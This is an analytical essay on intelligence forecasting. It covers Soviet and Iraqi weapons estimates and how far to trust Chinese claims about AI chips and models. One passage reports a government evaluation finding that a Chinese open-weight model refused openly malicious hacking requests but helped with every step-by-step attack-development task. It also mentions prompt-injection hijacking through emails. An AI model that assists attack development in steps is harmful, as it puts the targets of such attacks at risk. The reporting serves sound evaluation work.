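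The office that misjudged when the Soviet Union would have an atomic bomb also judged consistently in the late 1940s that the Soviet Union was unlikely to attack the West. Steury cites a study by another CIA historian that found this judgement timely and accurate. But this was easier to predict than the date of the bomb, because major wars are rare and a forecast of peace is usually right.

Studies that compare a whole class of estimates with the facts are more useful than single cases, but they can be selective too. Verrier, in the RUSI Journal, compared American assessments of early Soviet jet fighters from 1945 to 1953 with production figures from Russian sources. He wanted to explain why the United States overestimated Soviet air power, so his results cannot show how often it got other weapons right. Friedman's survey of NATO and partner officials found marked overconfidence. It did not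 select judgements that had failed, but the officials answered quickly, so the results may not apply to estimates that took months.

Selection also makes it hard to tell which habits cause failure, because the same habits may be just as common in forgotten estimates. Relying on American experience misled analysts estimating the date of the first Soviet bomb, but it helped their successors in 1960, who used American contractors' accounts of building missile sites to work out how much construction they should have been seeing.

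## Iraq's weapons and the misreading of its behaviour

In November 1990, three months after Iraq invaded Kuwait, American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq probably would not have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s. They had detected no formal, coordinated weapons programme, but Iraq had one. Partly because of this mistake, the same agencies judged in October 2002 that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme, when it was not.

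### The underestimate of 1991

After a US-led coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait, the United Nations required Iraq to give up its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and admit inspectors. In an early confrontation described in the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, Iraqis shot at inspectors who tried to follow a convoy carrying equipment away. Under threat of military action, Iraq let them see the cargo. It was a set of calutrons, machines that use magnets to separate the kind of uranium needed for a bomb. Iraq claimed they were for a civil programme.

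The inspections showed that Iraq had been working on several ways to enrich uranium. According to the WMD Commission's *Case Study* on Iraq, part of a 2005 report to the US president, the agencies concluded that Iraq "had been much closer to a weapon than virtually anyone expected". They had also underestimated its biological weapons. Before the war, they thought Iraq might have made up to 1,000 litres of biological agent, but in 1995 Iraq admitted to having made 30,165 litres.

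Analysts reasonably concluded that finding no evidence of a weapons programme should no longer reassure them. If an agency would miss a real programme half the time, finding nothing only halves the odds that one exists. But the failure of 1990 was a poor guide to how much the agencies would miss later, because inspectors worked in Iraq from 1991 to 1998 and bombing had destroyed most of the main nuclear sites.

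In 1997 the agencies estimated that Iraq would need five to seven years to make enough material for a bomb, but they could not tell whether it had started. As late as December 2000 they had seen no major step towards a new programme. Even so, by 2002 analysts worried that they might be facing another surprise like the one in 1991.

### The aluminium tubes

In March 2001 American intelligence learned that Iraq was trying to buy tubes of 7075-T6, a high-strength aluminium alloy, and a shipment seized abroad provided samples. The tubes had two plausible uses. One was as rotors in gas centrifuges, which enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas at high speed. The other was as bodies for the Nasser 81, an 81-millimetre artillery rocket that Iraq already made.

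The CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) thought the tubes were for centrifuges. So did the National Ground Intelligence Center, the US Army's experts on conventional weapons. The Department of Energy, which has most of the government's nuclear expertise, thought they were for rockets. The State Department's intelligence bureau and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) agreed with the Department of Energy. The table sets out the arguments, as the WMD Commission reports them.

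| Feature | Argument for centrifuges | Argument for rockets |
|---|---|---|
| Alloy | Strong enough for a fast rotor | Fourteen countries used it in rockets, and Iraq had told the IAEA in 1996 that it did too |
| Dimensions | Close to two old centrifuge designs | The same as the Nasser 81's tubes, including the wall thickness |
| Tolerances | Tighter than rockets seemed to need | Looser than those of Iraq's earlier centrifuges |
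| Price | Up to $17.50 each, which seemed high | A US manufacturer quoted $19.27 for a less precise tube |
| Quantity | A centrifuge plant needs thousands of rotors | Enough for at least 100,000 centrifuges, more than any country seeking a bomb had ever run |
| Iraq's statement that they were for rockets | A cover story | True |

The alloy suited both uses and the price was not high for either, so these facts did little to show which use Iraq intended. Secrecy about the purchase would have been equally uninformative, because Iraq was under sanctions and had reason to hide almost any military import.

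The tubes' dimensions were the evidence that best distinguished a rocket program from a centrifuge program. Someone ordering rocket bodies would naturally ask for the exact size of an existing rocket, while a centrifuge designer would have no technical reason to choose that size. Oak Ridge National Laboratory found that centrifuges made from the tubes could enrich uranium, but poorly. A prototype centrifuge that Iraq had built with German help before 1991 was four to five times as effective.

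As an illustration, suppose an analyst starts out 80 per cent sure that the tubes are for centrifuges. An exact match with the rocket has a probability of 0.9 if they are for rockets. If they are for centrifuges, a match by accident has a probability of only 0.02, but there is also a 10 per cent chance that Iraq copied the rocket's dimensions as a disguise:

P(exact match | centrifuges) = 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.118

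The match is then 7.6 times as probable if the tubes are for rockets, and the analyst's estimate falls from 80 per cent to 34 per cent. To stay at 80 per cent, the analyst would have to think a disguise about 90 per cent likely, even though disguising the tubes would have left Iraq with bad centrifuges. The former head of Iraq's enrichment programme later said that the disguise would have been little use, because Iraq had trouble importing any goods.

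CIA and DIA analysts concentrated on whether the tubes could work in a centrifuge. Every agency agreed that they could, but the likelihood ratio also depended on how well the tubes suited a rocket. On that question, the analysts missed information they could easily have had. The Army centre's two main rocket analysts did not know the Nasser 81's dimensions, which the Department of Energy had circulated in August 2001, yet their opinion made the CIA more confident. In September 2002 a CIA officer suggested getting the specifications of the Medusa, the Italian rocket that Iraq had copied. The agency refused, saying it already knew the tubes were for centrifuges.

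The tight tolerances were the best remaining argument for centrifuges. According to Brookings' *Technical Difficulties*, some engineers had suggested before the war that unskilled rocket builders who lacked confidence would copy a foreign design as exactly as possible. After the invasion, Iraqis gave a similar explanation to the Iraq Survey Group, which led the American search for the weapons. They said the rockets were inaccurate and the head of military industry wanted quick results, so engineers tightened the specifications without first finding the cause of the inaccuracy. The group also learned that Iraq already owned 500 tons of wider aluminium shafts, which would have suited centrifuges better, and was using them in its rocket programme. However, shortly before the war Iraq accepted cruder, locally made tubes for the same rockets, which fits the rocket explanation less well because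 it shows that Iraq did not strictly need the precise ones.

The Senate Intelligence Committee concluded in 2004 that the information available before the war already indicated that Iraq's aluminium tubes were for rockets, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iraq Intelligence Failures*. That conclusion is fair for the tubes' dimensions, which Iraq had declared years earlier, but less so for their tolerances, which puzzled even the investigators who could question the engineers.

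### Why Iraq obstructed inspectors

Iraq's treatment of the inspectors persuaded many governments that it still had weapons. Later evidence showed that Iraq had at first hidden real weapons, then destroyed them but could not prove it.

Iraqi leaders expected the inspections to end within weeks. When the inspections proved thorough, Saddam Hussein ordered his son-in-law Husayn Kamil to secretly destroy large numbers of undeclared weapons in July 1991, according to the Iraq Survey Group. Iraq also destroyed the records. The destruction removed much of the evidence that Iraq had lied to the inspectors, along with the evidence that it had disarmed.

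Kamil fled to Jordan in August 1995. Fearing what he might reveal, Iraq planted a mass of hidden documents at his chicken farm, so that he would take the blame, and handed them over. The regime hoped for credit from the UN. Instead, the UN and American analysts saw the disclosure as confirmation that Iraq had been deceiving them, and the inspections became more intrusive (Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, 2006). Iraqi leaders decided that no disclosure would end the sanctions, and later stopped cooperating.

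*Misreading Intentions*, the CIA's review of its own mistakes, dates the end of Iraq's major concealment to 1995. The agency finished the review in 2006 and released it in 2012, after a request by the National Security Archive (2012), a research organisation. According to passages printed by Time (2012), Iraq made "clumsy but genuine" moves towards openness, which analysts mistook for its old pattern of "cheat and retreat".

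Iraq kept blocking inspectors after 1995, but it had motives other than hiding weapons. The Washington Institute points out that the Special Republican Guard, which inspectors suspected of concealing missiles, also protected the regime. Inspectors who searched its bases might have learned how to reach Saddam, so he would probably have kept them out whether or not the bases held missiles. This made the refusals weak evidence of missiles.

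The misreading continued until the war. In February 2003 Colin Powell, the US secretary of state, told the UN about an intercepted conversation in which one Iraqi commander told another to remove mentions of "nerve agents". Powell took this as proof of concealment. A later Pentagon study of captured Iraqi records, summarised in the Arms Control Association's *Pentagon Details Hussein's Pre-Invasion Efforts*, found that Iraq was actually clearing out remnants of old programmes to pass inspection.

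Secrecy confused Iraqis as well. Captured senior officials thought for months after the invasion that Iraq might still have hidden weapons, according to the Pentagon study quoted in the Middle East Forum's *About Those Iraqi WMD*. A well-placed informer could therefore have sincerely told the CIA about weapons that did not exist.

### Did Saddam bluff to deter Iran?

A common explanation is that Saddam wanted Iran to believe he still had the weapons. He told FBI agents in June 2004 that the threat from Iran was a main reason he misled inspectors (National Security Archive, 2013). The Iraq Survey Group's final report, known as the Duelfer report, supports much of this explanation. Saddam believed that chemical weapons had halted Iranian offensives in the 1980s. According to the report, he felt he had to bluff, which made it too dangerous to show clearly that the weapons were gone.

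According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, however, the CIA's review found no evidence of a concerted effort by Iraq to keep up an illusion for its neighbours, only a general wish to look powerful. Iraq's actions also fit poorly with a deliberate bluff. A government trying to frighten Iran had little reason to hand over its documents in 1995 or to order its officers to remove the last traces of old programmes. The CIA now believes most of what Iraq was telling inspectors by the end of 1995 was accurate.

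Saddam's account deserves some caution. He was a prisoner talking to an American interrogator, and a story about outwitting Iran was more flattering than one about failing to convince the UN. The CIA's *Regime Strategic Intent* (2004), a chapter of the Duelfer report, acknowledges that other detainees feared prosecution. The lack of a written plan for a bluff is also only weak evidence against one, because Saddam gave such orders by word of mouth and officials appear to have burned many files. But a bluff aimed at Iran should still have left some trace, since Iran had to notice it.

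Both accounts can be partly right. Saddam's main aim was to end the sanctions, which required convincing the UN that he had disarmed. Some doubt about this remained, and he seems to have found it useful against Iran. This is a weaker form of the deliberate ambiguity that Baliga and Sjöström modelled. It helps explain why he did not do more to prove that the weapons were gone, but not why the obstruction began, because in 1991 Iraq was hiding real weapons.

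### Was the mistake reasonable?

In an estimate of October 2002, American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had biological weapons and up to 500 tons of chemical weapons, and that it was reviving its nuclear programme. All of this was wrong, although the agencies were right that Iraq had missiles that exceeded the UN's range limit.

Robert Jervis, the political scientist who distinguished signals from indices, thought the estimate was wrong but partly reasonable. Saddam had built these weapons, used some of them and lied about them, so it was more plausible that he was still hiding them than that he had secretly destroyed them and behaved as if he had not. Jervis thought better analysis would have made the agencies less certain but would not have led them to the opposite conclusion. He complained that the official inquiries relied too much on hindsight, but he also found that analysts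 had ignored negative evidence and failed to test alternative hypotheses.

The WMD Commission agreed that the starting hypothesis was "not unreasonable", but criticised analysts for coming to require proof that Iraq did *not* have weapons. When Iraq said that the tubes were for rockets, analysts treated this as a cover story and so as further support for the centrifuge theory. They would presumably have taken an admission as support too, but a denial and an admission cannot both raise the probability of a weapons programme.

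The agencies' stated confidence is much harder to defend than their suspicion. They had "high confidence" that Iraq had biological weapons, largely because one Iraqi engineer, code-named Curveball, described mobile laboratories. The foreign intelligence service that held him would not let Americans question him directly. The DIA distributed almost 100 reports from him, which may have looked like a large body of evidence, but he had made the story up. The estimate included a caveat that the agencies lacked specific information on many key aspects of Iraq's programmes, but its main judgements were flat assertions.

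Members of Congress saw even less of the doubt about Iraq's weapons. The CIA published an unclassified version of the intelligence estimate one week before Congress was due to vote on the use of force, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *A Tale of Two Intelligence Estimates* (2004). That version left out caveats, hedged wording and dissents, the National Security Archive notes.

The level of confidence analysts could justify also depended on the weapon. Biological agents can be made in small, ordinary-looking buildings, so failing to find them was only weak evidence that Iraq had none. Nuclear facilities are large, expensive and dependent on imports, and the Carnegie Endowment argued in 2004 that the extent of the nuclear threat had been "largely knowable at the time". The 1991 surprise led analysts to discount the lack of evidence for both kinds of weapon, although the lack of nuclear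 evidence should have reassured them much more.

Whether politics raised the stated confidence is still disputed. The WMD Commission found no evidence of political pressure on the analysts, who all denied changing their judgements because of it. But one of its interviews suggests a subtler influence. The Department of Energy rejected the tubes as evidence but still joined the majority in judging that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. Only the State Department's intelligence bureau dissented. The Department of Energy relied on weak signs, including a reported uranium deal with Niger that turned out to rest on forged documents. The department's analyst denied any pressure but admitted that it "didn't want to come out before the war" and say Iraq wasn't rebuilding the programme.

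Politics cannot fully explain the misreading, since the intelligence agencies had suspected Iraq of hiding weapons throughout the 1990s. The more basic failure was that few analysts seriously considered that Iraq had changed its behaviour after 1995. Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH), part of the remedy adopted afterwards, helps only if someone lists the right hypothesis.

### What carries over to AI chips

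The Special Republican Guard had a reason to turn inspectors away even if it had no missiles. Beijing likewise has a reason to reject Nvidia's chips even if Huawei's are poor. The most obvious reading of these refusals, that Iraq was hiding missiles and that Huawei's chips are good, ignores what each government wants to protect at home.

In 1995, analysts dismissed real disclosures because Iraq had lied before. An analyst convinced that China is bluffing could also dismiss a real improvement in Huawei's chips. Officials in Beijing may themselves be mistaken about what Huawei can make, as some Iraqi officials were when they suspected their own government of hiding weapons.

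Other parts of the comparison fail. The UN required Iraq to account for its weapons, so gaps in its records were at least a reason to ask questions. China has no duty to report how many chips it makes or owns, so its silence is normal. Iraq either had a stockpile or did not, whereas Chinese chips can be good enough to run models but not to train them. Saddam alone decided Iraq's weapons policy, while several ministries and many companies shape China's use of chips. They leave more evidence, but their actions are harder to attribute to a single plan.

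Analysts of Chinese AI also have an advantage that the CIA largely lacked in Iraq, because China sells or releases many of the products they study. They can measure a Huawei chip much as the CIA could have measured a Medusa rocket. But their estimates of how many chips China makes are harder to check. After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group could search Iraq's factories and question its engineers. No foreign team is likely to do that in China, so a wrong estimate of its chip output could go uncorrected for years.

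## Testing a rival's claims about chips and models

Anyone with enough computing power can download a Chinese open-weight model and check the scores its developer published. A laboratory can find out within a few days who made the processor in a Huawei phone. Testing a model on questions it has never seen requires writing new ones and keeping them secret. No outsider can inspect a Chinese factory's yields or DeepSeek's research budget. Promises about future products can't be checked until the promised date arrives.

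A company takes a bigger risk when it lies about something its customers can check, so such claims deserve more trust even before anyone checks them. Boasts that nobody can check are weaker evidence, because the company risks nothing by making them.

### What silence reveals

When a claim would be easy to check, a company's failure to make it is also evidence. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each explained why in 1981. Suppose chips score between 0 and 100 on a test that every buyer trusts, all scores are equally likely, and each chipmaker knows its own score. Buyers who see no score might assume the average of 50, so every chipmaker above 50 gains by publishing. The unpublished scores then average 25, so chipmakers above 25 gain by publishing too. This continues until only chipmakers with the lowest scores have no reason to publish, and buyers are right to assume that an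 unpublished score is close to 0.

The argument weakens if publishing hurts the company or if buyers don't know whether it has run the test. If publishing hurts a chipmaker as much as losing 10 points would, for example because it helps competitors, chipmakers with scores below 20 stay silent, and buyers should expect a silent one to have a score of 10. If half of all chipmakers have never run the test, those that ran it and scored below about 41 can stay silent and be mistaken for them. Silence then lowers a buyer's estimate only from 50 to about 41. The argument fails completely for a company that doesn't want to look strong.

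The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, unintentionally tested whether a company's silence about a subject means its model does badly on it. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) lists three subjects on which Z.ai, a Beijing company, had published no results for its model. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it was released. It was also probably better than other open-weight models at resisting hijacking, in which attackers hide instructions in the emails or documents an AI agent reads. Its safeguards were mixed, since it refused most openly malicious hacking requests but none of the tasks that involved developing an attack step by step. Anyone who took Z.ai's silence as a sign of poor results would have been wrong about two of the three subjects. Z.ai may not have run the tests, or may not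 have wanted to advertise the hacking skills of a model that anyone can download.

After Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, Chinese developers released only small, fast models for about three months, while American companies kept releasing flagships. 佘 (2026) reports in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* that observers took this as a sign that Chinese progress had depended on distilling American models, whose makers had just strengthened their defences against this. The lull was weak evidence, because developers often need months between flagships. On 24 October, Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, which ranked fourth in the world on one independent index. Outsiders cannot see what data Moonshot trained it on, so it is not the clear counterexample to the distillation claim that 佘 considers it to be.

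### Taking Huawei's chips apart

In August 2023 Huawei began selling a phone, the Mate 60 Pro, without saying how its processor was made. TechInsights, a Canadian company that takes chips apart, examined one for Bloomberg. Within days it found that SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, had made the processor with a 7-nanometre process, which US export controls were meant to keep out of its reach. The disclosure argument did not apply here. Huawei had kept quiet about good news, because a company under sanctions has reason to hide what its suppliers can do.

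The teardown showed that SMIC could make such a chip, but not how many it could make or at what cost. Gina Raimondo, then US commerce secretary, told Congress that September that she had no evidence China could make them at scale. Huawei later sold millions of the phones, which was better evidence of scale than any teardown, but the yield is still unknown.

Later teardowns were less favourable to Huawei. In 2025 commentators speculated that its new laptop processor was made with a 5-nanometre process, but TechInsights found the same 7-nanometre generation as before. TechInsights also opened samples of the Ascend 910C, Huawei's main AI chip at the time, and found processors made by TSMC in Taiwan and high-bandwidth memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. Huawei had apparently stockpiled these parts before tighter controls cut off the supply. Its sales of Ascend chips were therefore a poor guide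 to what Chinese factories could make.

Teardowns cannot yet settle the most important claim about Chinese manufacturing. In December 2025 Reuters reported, citing unnamed people, that a team including former ASML engineers had built a prototype extreme-ultraviolet lithography machine in Shenzhen. The machine produced extreme-ultraviolet light but had not made a working chip. The government aimed for working chips by 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 more realistic. In autumn 2026 Yu Chengdong, a senior Huawei executive, said China still depended on older lithography and that its extreme-ultraviolet machines were in development, according to 虎嗅网's *华为AI芯片，不够卖了* (2026). His statement fits the Reuters report but does little to confirm it, because he could have said the same if the prototype did not work.

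ASML needed about 18 years to get from its first prototype to chips in shops. As the American estimates of the first Soviet bomb showed, a follower can be much faster than the leader, especially if it employs the leader's former engineers. If the project succeeds, a processor made with the new machine will eventually reach a teardown laboratory, where outsiders can check this claim. If no such chip appears, they won't know whether the project has failed or is only late.

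### Huawei's roadmap and its shortage

In September 2025 Huawei published release dates for its AI chips up to 2028, starting with the Ascend 950PR in early 2026. Feith told the Senate in June 2026 that this chip had been on sale for three months, so it arrived roughly on time. Its successor, the Ascend 960, was still due in 2027 when Huawei was preparing to present it in September, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026).

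Huawei will not close its gap with Nvidia by keeping to its roadmap. Feith cites an analysis of both companies' plans in which Nvidia's best chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's, and could be 17 times as powerful by 2027. Companies rarely publish plans that undersell their products, so a gap that remains even if Huawei meets its targets is fairly strong evidence that Huawei trails Nvidia.

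The roadmap gave dates and specifications but not how many chips Huawei could make. In September 2026, Huawei admitted that it could not fully meet Chinese demand for AI chips and was limiting supplies abroad, according to Компьютерное Обозрение's *Huawei заявила про дефіцит AI-чипів та прискорення випуску нових поколінь* (2026), which relays a Reuters report. Shilov (2026), in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*, reports that the company had shelved its international launch. Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, said supply was far below domestic demand and urged suppliers to produce faster.

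Other evidence supports the admission. *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China* (Liang, 2026) reported in August that the 910C was sold out and that Chinese chips could not fully replace Nvidia's H200. By October, the price of a 950PR had risen from about 60,000 yuan at the start of the year to more than 80,000. 虎嗅网 attributes the increases mainly to the cost of high-bandwidth memory, so they are better evidence of a memory shortage than of enthusiasm for Huawei's chips. Demand was also unusually high because Beijing was keeping most of Nvidia's chips out.

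Xu also boasted that Ascend chips had probably overtaken Nvidia's in China, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026). Huawei based this on its own data and published neither the shares nor the method. The claim is easy to believe for official sales, which leave out smuggled and rented chips. Nvidia reported that licensed H200 sales to China made up less than 1 per cent of its $89 billion data-centre revenue in the quarter to July, or less than $890 million. But two governments had almost shut Nvidia out of the market, so Huawei's lead is little evidence that its chips are good.

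### What DeepSeek's $5.6 million paid for

DeepSeek published its best-known claim in a December 2024 technical report on its V3 model. It said training took 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips, and cost $5.576 million at an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour. DeepSeek's 2,048 chips would have needed about 57 days of continuous running to do this.

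According to the report, the $5.6 million figure leaves out earlier research and experiments. It also excludes salaries and the cost of buying the chips. DeepSeek later trained V3 further to produce R1, the reasoning model that made the company famous, and put the cost of that stage at $294,000, again counting only chip time. Many commentators nevertheless treated $5.6 million as the cost of building a leading AI company's technology from scratch. On 27 January 2025 Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of its market value, partly because investors feared that AI would need far fewer chips.

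Outsiders can check whether the training figure is plausible. V3 uses 37 billion of its parameters for each token, a word or part of a word, and DeepSeek says it trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter per token:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

The main stage of training took 2.664 million chip-hours, so each chip performed about 340 trillion operations a second. That is around 35 per cent of the H800's rated speed for 16-bit arithmetic, a normal rate for a large training run. DeepSeek used faster 8-bit arithmetic for much of the work, which made the rate easier to reach. The figures are consistent, but they don't prove the claim, because DeepSeek supplied both the number of tokens and the number of hours.

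Nobody outside DeepSeek can check the costs it left out of its $5.6 million figure, which covers only a final training run. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, estimated that the company's servers had cost about $1.6 billion in all, nearly 300 times as much. Both numbers could be right, because the higher one covers the equipment behind years of work. The lower figure is good evidence that DeepSeek trains efficiently, but it does not show that a country can reach the frontier with $5.6 million worth of chip time.

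### Public scores and private tests

Developers choose which test results to publish, and they can train their models on public test questions, deliberately or by accident. CAISI therefore adds its own tests. In April 2026 it evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the strongest Chinese model it had tested. On the tests DeepSeek had selected, the model matched American models released about two months earlier. CAISI (2026) found the model about eight months behind on CAISI's own set of tests, which it had fixed before seeing any results.

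To combine different tests, CAISI treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. A model with ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with this probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI then converts the abilities into a scale on which a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 had about 14 times the odds of solving any given task. The table shows some of the underlying percentage results from CAISI's two evaluations. GPT-5.4 mini is a smaller, cheaper OpenAI model.

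| Test | Questions | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.4 mini | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | Public | 97 | 99 | 90 | 100 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | Public | 90 | 91 | 87 | 96 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | Public | 74 | 75 | 73 | 81 |
| CTF-Archive Diamond (hacking) | Public | 32 | 39 | 32 | 71 |
| PortBench (software) | Private | 44 | 42 | 41 | 78 |

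GLM-5.2 trails GPT-5.5 by 6 points on the public software test and by 36 on the private one. Z.ai had placed its model's coding ability between Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but the model scored well below the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

GPT-5.4 mini shows the same pattern as the Chinese models. Unless OpenAI's small model had also trained on the public questions, a better explanation than Chinese developers training on them is that the public software test no longer separates good models from very good ones. The public hacking test still does, and the Chinese models trail by a wide margin there too. A test therefore needs to be hard enough, as well as have secret questions.

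DeepSeek's choice of tests fits the disclosure argument better than Z.ai's does. DeepSeek left out ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning on which CAISI scored its model at 46 per cent, compared with 63 for Opus 4.6 and 79 for GPT-5.5. It also left out PortBench, but that isn't evidence because DeepSeek had no access to the questions.

Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July with even bolder claims. On the tests Moonshot published, it beat Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on 30 of 35 and the stronger Fable 5 on 12, according to a count in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). It also tied with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in a public ranking of text models, according to *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (Axios, 2026). However, the British and American institutes found a large gap in hacking ability. In a simulated attack on a company network,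 Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the best American models reached between 28 and 29. In another test, according to NIST, it gained full control of the target program in none of 41 tasks, while the best models did so in an average of 20. These results cover only hacking, so Moonshot's claims about other work could still be right.

Kimi K3.1 Pro is the newest flagship with independent results. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* gives it 55 points on an index of ten tests, fourth among 215 models. At its launch in October, it was expected to cut the gap between the best open-weight and closed models from 12 points to 3. By 4 December it was 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026), because American companies had since released new ones. The gap will therefore usually look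 smaller just after a Chinese launch than just after an American one.

Averages over many releases avoid this problem. Epoch AI's average lag of 7 months covers gaps of 4 to 14 months. In hacking, UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* finds that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro were 4 to 7 months behind the frontier, compared with 6 to 10 months for open-weight models through most of 2025. UK AISI says it probably underestimated these models slightly, because it did not adjust its tests to get the best out of them.

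### When an admission is worth more than a boast

Companies want customers to think they have plenty of chips, whether or not they do. Suppose, for illustration, that 90 per cent of well-supplied companies would boast about their supply, and 70 per cent of companies with a shortage would too. A boast then favours ample supply by only 1.3 to 1. If 40 per cent of companies with a shortage would admit it, but only 5 per cent of those without one would claim to have one, an admission favours a shortage by 8 to 1. This is why an admission against a company's own interest is usually stronger evidence than a boast.

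The advantage disappears when companies can gain by claiming a shortage. If 30 per cent of well-supplied companies would complain of one to win a subsidy or an import permit, the ratio falls from 8 to 1.3, the same as for the boast. China's import permits of July 2026 give companies that want Nvidia's chips such an incentive. A Chinese executive might also complain to make China look harmless and persuade Washington to loosen its controls, but that is riskier because Feith cites such complaints as evidence that the controls are working.

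Huawei's September admission was only partly against its interest. It weakened the case for keeping Nvidia out of China, and limiting exports lost the company foreign customers. But saying "sold out" makes a manufacturer look good, and a public shortage strengthens Huawei's case for more factory capacity. The admission is still credible, mainly because the shelved foreign launch and the sold-out 910C also suggest a shortage.

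DeepSeek also admitted that V4 was about three to six months behind the best models, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*. Admitting this did the company little harm, because anyone could download the model and discover the gap. The figure is most useful as a lower limit on the gap, since DeepSeek had no obvious reason to exaggerate it. CAISI's estimate is higher, at eight months.

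### Who gains when China looks strong or weak

Chip sellers benefit when China looks able to manage without their chips, because export controls then seem pointless. Nvidia's Jensen Huang said in November 2025 that China would win the AI race, when the company wanted permission to sell there. In August 2026 Nvidia warned investors that its difficulties in China were helping competitors win customers and developers. A company can face legal trouble for hiding such a risk from investors, so the warning deserves more weight than Huang's prediction, although it also supports the policy Nvidia wants.

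American AI laboratories have mixed interests in how strong China appears. A strong China helps them argue for government support and against rules that might slow them down, while a weak one reassures their investors. If Chinese models are strong only because they copy American ones, the laboratories have a case for restrictions on distillation. Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's technology chief, told Axios that the laboratories' chief executives would hardly lobby against open-weight models unless they saw them as serious competition. But the executives could also be worried about misuse, so his inference has the same weakness as Andrew Ng's about the chip ban. Mozilla also has a stake, because it promotes open-source software.

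A November report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) attributes much of China's apparent progress to capabilities extracted from American models. The report comes from politicians who want to penalise that extraction. Even if they are right, a model built this way is as capable as the tests show. Their claim matters more for forecasts than for estimates of current capability, because Chinese progress would slow if American companies stopped the copying.

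A source with a stake in the outcome can still report an accurate number. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), published by the state-run China Daily, put the performance gap at a record low of about 3 per cent. That is close to the Stanford AI Index figure of 2.7 per cent, reported in April by Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026). China Daily's bias is more likely to show in its choice of a measure that makes the gap look small.

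CAISI has a stake as well, because it belongs to the department that runs US export controls. Its press release for its first evaluation of DeepSeek, in 2025, quoted the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, as saying that "American AI dominates". The measurements deserve more trust than his summary. CAISI reproduced some of the developers' published scores to check that it was running their models properly, and it used a prompt from Z.ai that raised GLM-5.2's mathematics results. However, it tested the American models with some safeguards switched off, so its figures compare the models at their best, and ordinary users of the American ones may get weaker performance.

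## Counting a rival's computing power directly

Testing a released model shows how good it is, but not how much computing power its developer has for building the next one. To estimate that, analysts count chips. The newsletter ChinaTalk attempted a full count for China in the spring of 2026. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* adds up the chips that Chinese companies imported legally, smuggled in, bought from Chinese suppliers or rented in foreign data centres. It converts each type of chip with this formula:

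H100-equivalents = number of chips × (peak speed of the chip / peak speed of an H100)

Peak speed is the number of 8-bit arithmetic operations a chip can perform per second. Huawei's Ascend 910C has about 77 per cent of an H100's peak speed, so 650,000 of them count as roughly 500,000 H100-equivalents.

| Channel | Estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
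| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Chinese suppliers | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
| Rented abroad | 1.03 million | 600,000–1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

The figure for legal imports is the most reliable, because Nvidia and AMD report their sales. The main uncertainty is exactly how many of Nvidia's A100s went to China, because the company sold that chip worldwide before the export controls of 2022. Nvidia made its later A800, H800 and H20 chips for the Chinese market. About 1.5 million H20s make up almost half of legal imports.

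Huawei accounts for more than three-quarters of the Chinese suppliers' total, and nine smaller companies supply the rest. Their sales reports give a fair idea of how many chips they have sold. The chips' advertised speeds are less certain, because Huawei's systems have not yet appeared in the independent ranking that ChinaTalk would use to check them.

Rental is the largest channel and the hardest to estimate. ChinaTalk started with data centres that Chinese companies are known to use, such as a ByteDance cluster run by Oracle in Johor, Malaysia. Where a site had no published chip count, it guessed a range. It then raised the total to allow for undiscovered sites. ChinaTalk also asked the four largest American cloud companies how much of their computing power served Chinese firms, but none would answer.

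The low end of the interval for the total is almost exactly the sum of the four low ends, and the high end is almost exactly the sum of the four high ends. Adding the ends this way would be right only if all four estimates were too low together or too high together. If their errors are independent, some will cancel, and a 90 per cent interval would run from roughly 2.2 to 4 million.

Another ChinaTalk author, Nick Corvino, instead estimated how much compute China would need to train its models and run them for users, and also arrived at about 2.8 million. Such close agreement between two very uncertain estimates must be partly luck, but it makes a large error less likely.

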